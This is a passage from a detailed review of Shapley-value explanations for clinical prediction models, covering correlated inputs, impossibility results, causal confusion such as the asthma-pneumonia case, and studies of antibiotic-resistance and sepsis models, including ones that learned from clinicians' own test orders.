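Conditional contributions have a different weakness. They depend on which inputs the developer lists. Suppose the chart includes the white count twice, in two units. Although the model and the patient are unchanged, the neutrophil contribution drops from 0.12 to 0.093 and each white count bar gets 0.053, so the two bars together now outweigh the only input the model uses.

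Both problems disappear when inputs are independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest redesigning models to use independent inputs. For the blood count, a developer could replace the total white cell count with the count of white cells other than neutrophils, which would probably overlap less with the neutrophil count.

A third approach uses knowledge of which input affects which. Steroids raise the neutrophil count, so we can replace the white count with the steroid dose, keeping the same patient and correlation. Bucur (2025) sets out three ways to divide the 0.20 of credit between the two inputs. The steroid dose gets 0 if credit goes only to direct effects on the output, 0.08 if the inputs share the indirect effect equally, and 0.16 if the root cause gets all of it. The neutrophil count gets the rest. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how to report direct and indirect effects separately,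 but someone has to supply the causal order first. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the answer is so sensitive to that order.

Correlation between inputs also limits what any ranking of them can achieve. Because neutrophil count and white cell count are correlated, two models can predict equally well even if one relies mostly on neutrophils and the other on the white count. A faithful ranking would order these inputs differently for each model, so the order may flip whenever the developer refits the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A chart can avoid this conflict by giving up completeness and leaving the two inputs unordered.

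### Large contributions and decisive ones

The invented patient with a 0.76 risk of resistance had contributions of 0.35 for a past resistant culture, 0.15 for recent antibiotics and 0.06 for a raised white count. Suppose the software recommends a broader drug when the risk is at least 0.72. Without the raised white count, the estimate would be 0.70, so even the smallest contribution is enough to change the advice. The estimate would also be well below 0.72 without either of the other two inputs, but those are past events, whereas the white count could change with tomorrow's blood test.

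With other thresholds, different inputs become decisive, although the contributions stay exactly the same:

| Threshold for the broader drug | Without white count (0.70) | Without past culture (0.36) | Without recent antibiotics (0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Advice changes | Advice changes | Advice changes |
| 0.60 | Same advice | Advice changes | Advice changes |
| 0.50 | Same advice | Advice changes | Same advice |
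| 0.30 | Same advice | Same advice | Same advice |

At a threshold of 0.30, even removing the culture would not change the advice by itself, although the culture has by far the largest contribution. Software could report this by removing each input in turn and checking whether the advice changes. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* lists the main factors behind a prediction and the factors that decisively affect the result as two separate kinds of explanation.

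Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a similar idea to make a much stronger objection. They look for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other inputs take, and call an input irrelevant if it belongs to none of these sets. Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no inputs. In clinical terms, the tree would flag a patient only if the first finding is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. For a patient with none of the four, the absence of the last three findings guarantees no flag, so the first finding is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, larger in size than the others' −0.12 each.

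Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible model with four yes/no inputs except the two that always give the same answer, which left 65,534. In 61.72% of these models, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. That figure overstates how often the problem occurs, because it counts a model even if only one of its 16 combinations is affected. Across all combinations in all models, the problem occurred in about 10%, and an irrelevant input ranked first in under 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any number of yes/no inputs.

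These counts treat every combination of inputs as equally common, which is never true of patients. The first finding in the example does affect the average output. Three of the 16 combinations produce a flag, so learning that the first finding is absent raises the chance of a flag from 3 in 16 to 3 in 8. The Shapley value correctly reflects that shift, but it is the wrong measure for a doctor who asks what guaranteed the result.

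Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, later blamed the table of outputs that the Shapley formula divides, not the formula itself. They propose tables based on whether the prediction stays the same. For example, a group of inputs can score 1 if it guarantees the result and 0 otherwise. The three relevant findings in the example then get a third each, and the irrelevant one gets nothing.

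### Choosing between two drugs

A doctor who asks "why this drug?" often means "why this drug and not the other one?" Suppose a model predicts how likely each of two drugs is to stop the patient's infection:

| | Drug A | Drug B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for reference patients | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Age | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Past culture | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| White count | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
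| **Score for this patient** | **0.90** | **0.65** | **+0.25** |

Age has the second-largest bar on drug A's chart, but it does not affect the choice between the two drugs because it lowers both scores equally. Only the culture result favours drug A.

The subtraction is valid because the Shapley contributions for a weighted combination of models are the same weighted combination of each model's contributions. Janzing and colleagues call this property linearity. The difference between the scores is a combination with weights of 1 and −1, so subtracting the two charts gives exactly the contributions that the software would calculate for the difference directly.

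Both charts must use the same reference population, the same version of the Shapley value and the same scale. The starting values also affect the comparison. If drug B worked for 90% of reference patients instead of 80%, and its contributions were unchanged, its score would be 0.75. The gap of 0.15 would then consist of +0.25 from the culture and −0.10 from the difference in how often the two drugs work among reference patients. A list of inputs would leave out the −0.10 because no input accounts for it.

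Kumar and colleagues cite research suggesting that people generally explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen, answering the question "Why P rather than Q?" In a standard chart, Q is the average output, which may not match any real patient, let alone an alternative the doctor is considering.

They also question the linearity property (additivity), which game theorists have described as less innocuous than the other Shapley rules. In one of their examples, a model multiplies two inputs that each average zero. If a patient's values are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets 5, although the second value is much further from its average in absolute terms. The equal split is defensible, since setting either input to zero would make the output zero, but the bars don't show which value was larger. The drug comparison is still a good reason to keep the property,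 because the subtraction wouldn't work without it.

### What happens if an input changes

A positive contribution for C-reactive protein (CRP) does not necessarily mean that a higher CRP would raise the predicted risk, though a doctor might read it that way. For a model with only one input, the contribution is the patient's output minus the average output. Suppose two models that use only CRP both give a patient a risk of 0.30, and both average 0.20 across the reference population. CRP's contribution is 0.10 in both, even if risk is still rising at this patient's CRP in one model and has passed its peak and is falling in the other.

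Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and when a model is a plain sum of separate effects, each input must get the contribution it would get on its own.

The central step in the proof shows that any contribution can occur with any model behaviour near the patient's value. A user who sees only the contribution therefore can't reliably tell whether the predicted risk rises, falls or stays the same as the input increases near that value. The guaranteed sensitivity and specificity of any rule for interpreting the contribution add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

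The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and that some of the reference population lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. This is usually true of neural networks but not of linear models, where a doctor can work out the effect of any change from the contribution and the patient's distance from average. The theorem as stated doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps, but the CRP example works just as well for them.

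A worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist, but a model fitted to hospital records may be less misleading, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For one simple family of curves, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, none of them patient records. They tested whether contributions could be used to predict which way a change in an input would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

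Their remedy is to run the model again with the changed input. If a doctor wants to know how a CRP of 100 would change the estimate, the software can enter 100 and show the result. Broader questions take more runs. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs. The check catches over 90% of sensitive models, with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too steeply. For a typical risk model, that many runs take a modest amount of computing.

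The contributions can still be a correct division of the patient's difference from average, but the theorem means that a doctor can't use them to predict how the estimate would change with a new result.

### A model's reason, a cause and a medical justification

Rerunning the model with a changed input shows how its estimate would change, but may not show what would happen to the patient. Freiesleben, in a thesis on the philosophy of explainable AI, distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the thing it models, and associations from causes. A past resistant culture is a reason for the model's estimate because resistant organisms often persist, but the laboratory report does not cause the resistance. Deleting the report would lower the estimate without changing the bacteria.

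Steroids are a more awkward case because they raise the neutrophil count, as infection does. Among patients with the same high count, those on steroids may be less likely to have an infection, since the drug already explains the result. An accurate model could therefore lower its estimate of infection risk for patients on steroids, and a faithful chart would show this even though steroids weaken the immune system. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that two inputs are enough to produce this kind of misleading association. Correcting it requires causal knowledge that patient data alone can't supply, so *cc-Shapley* builds that knowledge into the calculation. Past treatment can mislead in a similar way, as in a well-known model that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

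Confusing what affects the model's output with what affects the patient becomes dangerous when someone uses a contribution chart to choose a treatment. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) gives the example of an intensive care model that predicts death. If a drug appears among the contributions, a clinician who starts or stops it for that reason is assuming that the change would affect the patient's survival as well as the model's output. *To explain or not to explain?* likewise warns that clinicians may wrongly assume that a plausible association is causal.

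A medical justification sometimes doesn't need to identify a cause, and identifying one isn't enough. Doctors accept a past resistant culture as a reason to choose a broader drug, even though the culture report itself doesn't cause resistance. But they would also ask how old the culture was, whether it came from the same part of the body, whether the patient is allergic to the drug, and how much harm a wrong choice would do. The chart for drug A contains none of this information, so it could explain perfectly why the score was 0.90 and still be a poor reason to prescribe the drug.

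### Validation or simpler models instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), argue for relying on thorough validation instead of case-by-case explanations. An explanation may show which inputs mattered, but the doctor still has to judge whether the model used them sensibly, and people tend to assume that it used them as they would have. Doctors also prescribe many drugs whose mechanism is only partly understood, because trials have shown that they work.

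Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe what validation involves. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the population that supplied the training data. External validation uses different patients, often from other hospitals or later years. Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. For example, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 15%, about 15 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated.

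The case for validation is very strong here. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 22% risk of a resistant infection, but only 10% turn out to have one. The starting average and the contributions would still add up to 22%, so nothing in the chart could reveal the error. A calibration study would reveal it by comparing the predicted risk with the observed rate.

Ghassemi would keep explanations for auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of her talks. A developer who finds that a model relies heavily on which ward ordered a test can investigate before the model affects any patient.

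Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. Validation describes how a model performs across many patients, but the doctor is deciding how to treat one. If the largest contribution comes from a procalcitonin result that was never measured, or from another patient's culture, the doctor has good reason to discount the advice, however well the model did in its trials. This is probably the best argument for showing contributions at the bedside. It justifies rejecting advice more readily than accepting it, because an estimate can be badly calibrated even when all the inputs shown are sensible. It also assumes that doctors will notice the odd input.

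*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) cautions against requiring after-the-fact explanations of black-box models, which are too complicated for anyone to follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already gone further in a 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. She thinks developers should instead build models that people can read in full, such as a short points score. In her experience, these are often as accurate as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, as they are in most patient records.

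Her first argument works better against LIME, which fits a simple copy of the model, than against Shapley values, which don't try to copy it. An exact Shapley value is a correct summary that leaves a lot out. But the practical case for simple models is good, because they reduce or remove several of the problems in this section. In a model that only adds up a separate effect for each input, the contributions fully account for the output, and a doctor can work out by hand how a new result would change it.

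A short score still has the other problems. If it includes both the neutrophil count and the white count, it has to divide the weight between them, and a negative weight on steroids is just as misleading when clinicians can see it. Simplicity may not help people use a model well, either. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following it when they should have, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

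If the complicated model really is more accurate, choosing a more readable one will give some patients worse predictions. But a slightly less accurate model could do more good if doctors understand when to overrule it. Most developers have not taken Rudin's advice. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, methods that explain a finished model still dominate clinical AI.

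Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object that in all these proposals the software gives the doctor a finished answer. They argue that so-called decision support mostly competes with the doctor's judgement, and that the "support" consists largely of justifying the software's conclusion. In their main example, sepsis, two patients can have identical measurements at a given moment although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model that uses only those measurements will give both patients the same prediction, and so the same contributions. Sokol and colleagues would prefer tools that follow how a patient changes over time and help the doctor reason about it, for example by estimating when to give antibiotics.

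## What hospital records show about the inputs behind antibiotic predictions

Most of the evidence on antibiotic models comes from old hospital records. Researchers train a model on some past patients, test its accuracy on others, and publish the average size of each input's contribution to its predictions. If the top inputs are ones doctors would also look at, they usually count this in the model's favour.

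### Predicting resistance in Birmingham

*Informing antimicrobial stewardship with explainable AI* (Cavallaro, Moran and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,190 admissions to a Birmingham hospital trust between 2010 and 2016. In each, the laboratory had grown *Escherichia coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from the patient's blood or urine. The median age was 78, but patients from the trust's specialist unit for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that causes repeated lung infections, were much younger.

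The team built a separate model for each of four antibiotics. The 125 inputs included age, diagnoses, time spent in hospital, antibiotics given and earlier culture results. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The team used TreeSHAP to calculate each input's contribution in log-odds.

The table gives each model's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with resistant bacteria than to a randomly chosen patient without them. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

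| Antibiotic | All inputs | Only inputs available at admission | Without past resistance results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-amoxiclav | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Meropenem | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Piperacillin/tazobactam | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Past resistance to the same drug was by far the strongest input, adding more than 1 to the log-odds of resistance. About 37% of the admissions tested for co-amoxiclav had resistant bacteria, and adding 1 to the log-odds would raise a 37% risk to about 61%. Past use of a drug mattered less. Earlier ciprofloxacin treatment added between 0.2 and 0.7 to the log-odds of ciprofloxacin resistance.

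The last column of the table shows how much worse the predictions get without past cultures, so it is better evidence of their importance than the contributions are. Meropenem is the exception. Cavallaro and colleagues suspect that its model did so well because patients with cystic fibrosis kept returning, and their resistance is easy to predict. If so, an AUROC of 0.99 is weak evidence of how well the model would work at a hospital without a cystic fibrosis unit.

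The team also gave each prediction an uncertainty score, 2P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of resistance. The score is 0 when P is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when P is 0.5. Predictions with low scores were usually right, and errors were more common at high scores. This is some evidence of good calibration, since a well-calibrated model's average squared error should be half this score. But the score depends only on P, so it could be low even when the prediction is wrong, for example for a patient whose past cultures are at another hospital.

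### Fewer mismatched prescriptions, on paper

The Birmingham doctors often prescribed a drug that failed to stop at least one of the patient's bacteria in the laboratory. Cavallaro and colleagues called this a mismatch. They simulated withholding the drug from the patients with the highest predicted risk of resistance, using only information available at admission.

| Antibiotic | Mismatches in doctors' prescriptions | First simulation | Second simulation |
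|---|---|---|---|
| Co-amoxiclav | 34% | 17% | 31% |
| Ciprofloxacin | 20% | 6% | 16% |
| Meropenem | 26% | 2% | 20% |
| Piperacillin/tazobactam | 23% | 14% | 22% |

The first simulation withheld co-amoxiclav from 638 of the 1,864 patients who had received it. The drug was a mismatch for 421 of them but would have worked for the other 217. The simulation also used the final culture results to set how many patients to label as resistant, and a hospital wouldn't have those results at admission. The second simulation withheld the drug from fewer patients, to keep the number of effective prescriptions the same as the doctors'. It avoided only 74 of the 631 co-amoxiclav mismatches.

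So most of the benefit in the first simulation depends on moving many patients to another drug, and the simulation doesn't check whether that drug would have worked or how broad its spectrum would have been. Withholding co-amoxiclav from a third of patients could be good or bad, depending on what they get instead. Both simulations used only the predicted probabilities, not the contributions, although the paper presents the contributions and the simulation results together as support for adopting the system.

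### Predicting the switch to tablets

Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024) studied the switch from a drip to tablets in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making*, using records from 10,362 intensive care stays in the United States. They started with ten routine measurements related to the UK switching criteria, such as heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. They left out the white blood cell count and C-reactive protein, partly because the results were often missing and partly because the UK criteria don't require them.

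Software turned the ten measurements into 960 inputs for each day, describing averages, trends and patterns over time. The developers used SHAP values to help cut these down, and a search algorithm then produced one set of five inputs and another of 37. The display designed for clinicians instead showed similar past patients and how closely they resembled the current one.

On patients from the same hospital whom the team had held back for testing, the neural networks reached AUROCs of 0.78 with five inputs and 0.80 with 37. A simple rule based on temperature and an early warning score reached 0.66. After retraining on data from other US hospitals, both networks scored 0.72. (The paper reports a different AUROC for each cut-off, which suggests that the team calculated it from yes-or-no answers. The usual calculation would probably give somewhat higher figures.)

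The two leading inputs were how predictable the patient's systolic blood pressure had been over the whole stay and how predictable their heart rate had been that day. Bolton and colleagues note that doctors also wait for vital signs to settle before switching.

The records didn't show when a patient became fit to switch, so the team trained the model on what doctors did. A day on intravenous antibiotics counted as "don't switch", and a day on tablets alone counted as "switch". At the more lenient cut-off, the switch predicted by the 37-input model came earlier than the real one for 51% of patients. Some of those patients may have been ready, and their doctors may not have reconsidered the drip. Others probably had a reason to stay on it that the ten measurements didn't capture, such as poor absorption from the gut. The records don't contain enough information to tell these two groups apart.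 Patients went home sooner when the predicted and actual switches were close together, but recovering patients tend to switch and leave early whether or not a model is used.

The vital-sign forecasts of Ross and colleagues avoid this problem, because they can be checked against records of whether all five signs stayed in the normal range over the next 12 hours. The team tested the system on 6,333 admissions to US intensive care and 10,584 to a London hospital group, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. Of the five patients ranked highest each day in London, 88% stayed in range, compared with 40% of all patients. A rival model ranked patients slightly better on some measures, but it couldn't give doctors a forecast for each vital sign. A forecast temperature is arguably a better explanation than an input's contribution, because the doctor can check it against the thermometer the next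 morning. Staying in range is only part of being ready for tablets, and the doctor has to assess the rest without the system.

### What agreement with medical knowledge proves

Other resistance models have similar leading inputs. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), Lewin-Epstein and colleagues predicted resistance to five drugs using 2,235 to 4,360 laboratory tests per drug. Previous resistant bacteria and earlier antibiotic use were among the top inputs. The AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.79 without the bacterial species, which is usually unknown when a doctor chooses the first drug, and 0.80 to 0.88 when the model was given the species. In *Prediction of Antimicrobial Resistance in People Living With Cystic Fibrosis* (2026), resistance over the past two years or longer ranked above more recent resistance for every drug. The order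 differed in the non-*Pseudomonas* group, where antibiotic use and results from the last six months seemed more useful.

This kind of agreement is worth checking because a resistance model that did not use past resistance would probably have a fault, such as a broken link between the laboratory's database and the patient's record.

Finding the expected inputs at the top is much weaker evidence that the model is good, partly because the developers chose the inputs. Bolton and colleagues took theirs from the switching criteria, so the leading inputs were bound to relate to those criteria. In *A consensus-weighted multi-agent ensemble feature selection framework for antibiotic susceptibility prediction* (2026), a study of children with respiratory disease, the antibiotic being tested and the organism the laboratory had grown contributed most to the predictions. It is hard to see how a working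 model could have ranked them lower. The paper also warns that SHAP values don't directly measure how much each input improves the predictions.

Specialists can also find medical explanations for many results after seeing them. In Birmingham, receiving co-amoxiclav at any time during the stay slightly lowered the predicted resistance to it. Cavallaro and colleagues suggest that doctors may have prescribed it after the laboratory had ruled out resistance. Receiving it in the first 72 hours raised the predicted resistance, which they suggest is because co-amoxiclav is the usual first choice before results arrive. Past treatment with cefotaxime also lowered the predicted resistance, and they suggest that co-amoxiclav might therefore be a safe choice for such patients. These explanations could all be true, but finding one hardly tests the model if a plausible explanation is available whether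 an input raises or lowers the prediction. A fairer test would ask specialists to write down, before they see the results, whether they expect each input to raise or lower the predicted resistance.

A model can use the right inputs, with each affecting the prediction in the right direction, and still be badly calibrated. Its most sensible inputs may also arrive too late to help. *Development and validation of a machine learning–based early warning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts resistance to carbapenems, a group of broad antibiotics that includes meropenem, in *Klebsiella* bloodstream infections. The leading inputs are the laboratory's results for other antibiotics, such as ceftriaxone and cefoxitin. These inputs make biological sense, but a doctor choosing the first drug doesn't have those results yet.

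### A normal result at four in the morning

A hospital record describes what the staff did as well as the patient's condition. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much this matters, using records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared two predictions of whether a patient would be alive three years later, one based on the test result and the other on the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind.

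Of patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient, so the hour of the test provided information that the count didn't. The gap between tests was also informative. Three-year survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, compared with 95.3% after a high count taken at least a year after the previous one.

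Merely having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were less likely to die. The team could compare the timing of a test with its result for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them (68%).

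Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, each with one kind of test, and their data are now about 20 years old. A model that included diagnoses and vital signs would probably depend less on the time of a test. Some laboratory values also vary naturally over the day. But the findings still make a contribution chart harder to interpret. If a model's inputs include the time of a test, part of the contribution shown for "white count 8.2, 4 am" reflects that a doctor was worried enough to order it. Even without the time, the inputs often show whether somebody ordered the test, because the value is either there or missing.

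### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a misleading input comes from a 1990s project to decide which patients with pneumonia needed a hospital bed. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

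The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, and they had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, but they chose logistic regression over the networks because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs, plus a few for pairs of inputs. A person can inspect every curve. The model was at least as accurate as the less readable ones they tried, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project hadn't noticed the last two. Caruana's team suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more intensive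 care. An expert could delete or redraw such a curve.

The asthma example strongly supports examining a model's inputs before anyone uses it, but gives less support for showing charts at the bedside. The developers found the error by looking at the whole model, and they had time to ask why the curve sloped the wrong way. A doctor looking at one patient's chart would see asthma as one small negative bar among many. The check also works best when the error is obvious. Most doctors know that asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia, but few have a firm view on how much a past course of cefotaxime should change the risk of co-amoxiclav resistance.

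Missing values also affected the model's predictions. The records listed blood urea, a test of kidney function, as 0 when nobody had measured it, and a 0 lowered the predicted risk, apparently because doctors hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked well. A chart that listed "urea: 0" as a reassuring result would present a doctor's impression as a laboratory value.

### The doctor's own suspicion

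Some model inputs reflect what the doctor already suspects, and orders for antibiotics and blood cultures are the clearest case. A doctor who suspects sepsis sends a blood culture and starts an antibiotic. If a sepsis model uses those orders as inputs, its risk estimate goes up, and the doctor receives an alert about a patient she is already treating. The alert is partly based on her own judgment, so it is not the independent second opinion it appears to be.

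Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in the first version of a sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The team then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time allowing fewer of its predictions to count:

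| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC was 0.53 when the team counted only predictions made before the culture order, and 0.61 when it counted only those made before an order for fluids. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspects some of the model's data encode, perhaps unintentionally, clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

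The model's reliance on clinicians' existing suspicion may not explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the model has less information of every kind. The method also used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, which may have raised the scores of patients who never developed sepsis, because they often had more time to reach a high score. This could explain why the last AUROC is slightly worse than chance. Still, the model didn't work before doctors had made up their minds, which is when it would have to work to be useful to them.

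Better design can largely solve the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. They suggest that the first version may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as inputs. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. It still produced many false alarms. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

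Another sepsis model, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), lost little or no accuracy when the researchers excluded predictions made after culture and antibiotic orders. But under one definition of sepsis, excluding predictions made after the first lactate order reduced its AUROC to 0.75. Developers therefore need to test several kinds of order, because any of them can reflect a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis.

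Contributions can help to find this fault if the input's name shows that it reflects a clinician's decision. A doctor who sees "blood culture ordered" at the top of the list will recognise her own decision and can discount the alert. She is less likely to notice if the same information comes from a lactate result, which exists only because someone ordered the test.

Resistance models contain similar inputs. Tube feeding ranked first in the model from *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), which predicts multidrug-resistant infections in intensive care, and opioid use ranked near the top. Length of stay and ventilator use were among the leading inputs in *Risk prediction of carbapenem-resistant Pseudomonas aeruginosa infection in children* (2026). A ventilator tube can let bacteria into the lungs, so ventilator use may itself raise the risk. Opioid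 use is more likely a sign that a patient is very ill or has had surgery. A model can predict well without separating causes of risk from signs like these, and a chart of its leading inputs shows both in the same way.

The link between such inputs and risk also depends on local habits. If a hospital starts tube feeding earlier, or sends cultures for everyone with a fever, the patients with these inputs in their records will be less sick on average, and the model may overestimate their risk until someone updates it.

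The contributions in the published Birmingham charts came from models that could use drugs given later in the stay and the length of the stay. Cavallaro and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed without this later information. But a doctor at admission would see different contributions, because several of the inputs in the charts would not exist yet.

### From better predictions to better prescribing

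None of these studies can show that doctors would have prescribed better with the software. The Birmingham simulations assume that doctors follow every recommendation. Real doctors would ignore some, perhaps ones they should have followed, and the records can't show which because the doctors in them never saw the software's predictions or charts. An experiment with clinicians has since tested the switching model's advice.

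Another limit is that everyone in the Birmingham data had a culture that grew bacteria. A doctor choosing a first drug also treats patients whose cultures will turn out negative, and some who have no infection. The study does not show how the model would perform for these patients, or how many would receive a broader drug than they needed because of a high predicted risk.

In *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026) recommend testing models on new patients at several hospitals and measuring the time to effective treatment, the days of antibiotics and the use of narrower drugs. They also want developers to weigh the harms of missed resistance against those of unnecessary broad antibiotics, which an AUROC doesn't do. A study would also have to give some doctors the advice with the chart of contributions and others the same advice without it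 to find out whether the contributions add anything.

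## Computer tests of whether contributions are faithful and stable

Before any trial with doctors, a developer can use just the model and some patient records to test whether the contributions describe the model correctly and whether repeating the calculation gives the same answer. These tests are all indirect, because there is no list of correct contributions for a trained model to check against.

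### Removing the top inputs

If an input drove a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. A deletion test removes the input with the largest contribution, then the next largest, and so on, and records how far the output falls at each step. For the invented patient with a 0.76 risk of resistance, removing the past culture, then the recent antibiotics, then the white count lowers the risk to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.20, an average drop of 0.49 from the original risk. Removing them in the opposite order lowers the risk to 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20, an average drop of 0.29. The test depends only on the order of the inputs, so a chart with the right order but badly wrong contribution sizes would still pass.

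*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* reports a deletion test on 3,670 patients, using a model that predicts a patient's risk after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The researchers replaced each patient's top inputs, up to ten of them, with the values of other real patients. They then measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell:

| Order of removal | Average drop in probability | Steps at which the prediction changed |
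|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 35.0% |
| LIME | 0.225 | 20.7% |
| Random | 0.039 | 3.9% |

Both methods clearly found inputs that affected the model's output. SHAP's lead over LIME is less impressive than it looks because SHAP, like the test, replaces inputs with other patients' values.

Like interventional contributions, a deletion test can involve impossible patients, such as one with more cancerous lymph nodes than the surgeon removed. A large change in the output may then only show how the model responds to such inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires contributions to predict what happens when someone changes the inputs, and requires those changes to be of a kind that occurred in training. A developer could meet the second requirement by hiding inputs at random during training.

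Another test is to remove the top inputs from everyone's records, retrain the model and see how much accuracy it loses. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that this requires access to the model, which a hospital that bought the software may not have. Retraining also produces a different model. If the original relied on the neutrophil count, the new one could use the white count instead and lose little accuracy, even though the contributions were correct for the original.

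Deletion tests can also miss an important input when another input can take its place. Suppose a patient has two past resistant cultures, and the model predicts a high risk if either is present. Removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither seems to matter. A test that keeps one culture and removes everything else makes each culture look important, because either alone is enough to produce the high risk. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that published tests can rank the same two explanations differently. A supplier that reports a single faithfulness score may therefore have picked the test on which its method does best.

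### Planting a known signal

Researchers can get closer to a known correct answer by simulating outcomes that depend on inputs they choose. They then train a model on the data and check whether the explanation method finds those inputs. The leukaemia experiment with simulated drug responses was a test of this kind.

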